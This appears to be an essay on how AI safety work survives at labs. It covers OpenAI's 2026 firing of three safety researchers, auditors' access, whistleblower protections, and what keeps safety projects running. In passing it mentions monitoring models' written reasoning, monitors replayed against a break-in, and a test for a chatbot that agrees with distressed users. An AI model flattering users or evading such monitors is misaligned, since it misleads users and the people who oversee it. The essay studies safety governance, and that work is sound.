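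Superalignment fits this pattern fairly well, but not every case does. Spreading specialists among other teams can bring them closer to the people who train and release models, which was Mark Chen's reason for reorganising OpenAI's safety staff in 2026. A better check than the organisation chart is who now has the old team's tasks and whether they would get into trouble for not doing them.

OpenAI's Preparedness team does better on that check. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of the team to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by the following spring, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. OpenAI's framework still required someone to run the tests before the next launch, whereas two changes of leader in a year could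 easily have ended a research programme built around one person. The tests may still have been worse than they would have been under a stable team.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning before they joined OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that both had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

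OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it called the matter a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or what each person did with it.

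The three researchers give different accounts of what they heard:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
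- Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. He had been working across the company on its commitments to keep models monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article revealed part of the design of its Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some had set messages to disappear. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according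 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers deny leaking to the press or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had reason to be nervous, because a new architecture is worth a lot to competitors and authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met. Both explanations could be true. A company can find a real violation and punish it more severely because the person has been inconvenient, or overlook the same violation in someone else. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to tell which happened here. Disappearing messages make this harder, since the company can't show what they contained and the researchers can't use them to clear their names.

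### How much can an employee tell an auditor?

Korbak's contact with METR was induced work, since OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had assigned him to deal with it. He had some discretion over what he said and how he said it. Such discretion is hard to avoid, because a useful auditor asks questions that the company didn't expect, so nobody can list all the permitted answers beforehand.

Answering an auditor's questions is also risky for the employee. Suppose he answers 200 questions during an investigation, and each answer has a 0.5% chance of looking like a violation when the security team reads it later. The chance that at least one will is 63%. If he could lose his job for one bad answer, it would be sensible to send every question to a lawyer or say as little as possible, which would make the audit worse. A lab can have strict secrecy and a good audit only if it sets out what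 is off limits, provides a channel that keeps records, and names somebody who can approve a doubtful answer the same day. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had done all this for Korbak.

The dispute also shows a limit to letting researchers choose their own work. A manager may assume that freedom to choose topics doesn't include freedom to share information, while the researcher assumes that sharing results with outside experts is part of doing the research well. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

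The three wrote that their abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". That is plausible, and Wang warned colleagues they could be next. But nobody has published evidence of how many concerns staff raised before and after October. The researchers whose worries helped hold back GPT-6.1 Astra spoke up in September, so we can't infer from their example what people would do now.

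*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise from Sam Altman not to fire people who share safety information.

The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it didn't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside organisations whose staff will assess models and safeguards from inside the company. The programme has protocols for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publication, matters that Korbak seems to have had to judge for himself.

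NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were still disappointed. Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot doesn't keep that promise. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils different commitments, made under an agreement with the White House.

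### What protection do staff have?

In 2024 the main problem was what people could say after they left. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers the aftermath, including the "right to warn" letter that 13 current and former lab employees published that June. The signatories asked for an end to agreements that bar criticism, an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

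Anthropic adopted some of this. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, promised that staff could anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them go to the board if the report was about that officer. The company said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Its 2026 noncompliance reporting and anti-retaliation policy is part of the same system.

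California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, adds legal protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

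These protections leave several gaps:

- A noncompliance policy covers broken rules. An employee who thinks the rule itself is too weak, or who has found a danger it doesn't mention, may have nothing to report under it.
- California's law doesn't list non-profit evaluators among the recipients it protects, so it would probably not help someone who confides in METR. Its special protection also misses the product engineer who comes across a danger outside her job.
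- An employer can't fire someone for raising a concern but can fire the same person for another reason, and the two sides will often disagree about which reason was the real one.

The last gap also came up at OpenAI in February 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* recounts the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". An anti-retaliation policy is much more useful if someone independent of management decides such disputes.

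Job security for employees doesn't ensure that anyone will act on their warnings. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors built after an attack have an advantage in spotting it, so this doesn't prove that the employees' advice would have prevented the break-in. It does suggest that they were asking for the right thing, which no one was obliged to provide.

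### What keeps a project going

The projects that outlasted their founders usually had at least one of four things. None is completely safe:

| What the project has | Where it helped | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A budget that renews itself | Compute for monitoring at OpenAI grows with the use of its models | Management can change the formula |
| An owner whose job somebody must fill | Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a new lead when the old one stepped down | A reorganisation can abolish the job |
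| A written requirement | OpenAI's Preparedness tests continued through two changes of leader | Leaders can rewrite it, or staff can follow only the wording |
| Code in use | OpenAI kept using RLHF after several of its developers left | It can go out of date if nobody maintains it |

Code in use is probably the hardest to remove, because someone has to do the work of removing it and then deal with whatever breaks. RLHF also had paying customers. Engineers would be glad to get rid of a monitor that mostly produces false alarms, so a written requirement matters more there. A budget tends to go to whoever asks next if no one owns it, and a project owner without a budget is in roughly the position that Leike described.

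A senior ally can keep work going for a time without any of these. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed Korbak and Balesni's 2025 paper and worked on the November study of monitorability, which came out weeks after they left. Their cause therefore still had a powerful supporter at the company, though he could leave too.

The imaginary engineer who tests in the evenings whether a chatbot agrees with distressed users can prepare for her departure by getting the test into the set that runs automatically on every new model, with a colleague's name on it and a short explanation of what a bad result means. A later manager who dislikes the test would then have to switch it off and tell that colleague why. If the test stays on her laptop, it will stop running when she leaves, perhaps without anyone noticing.
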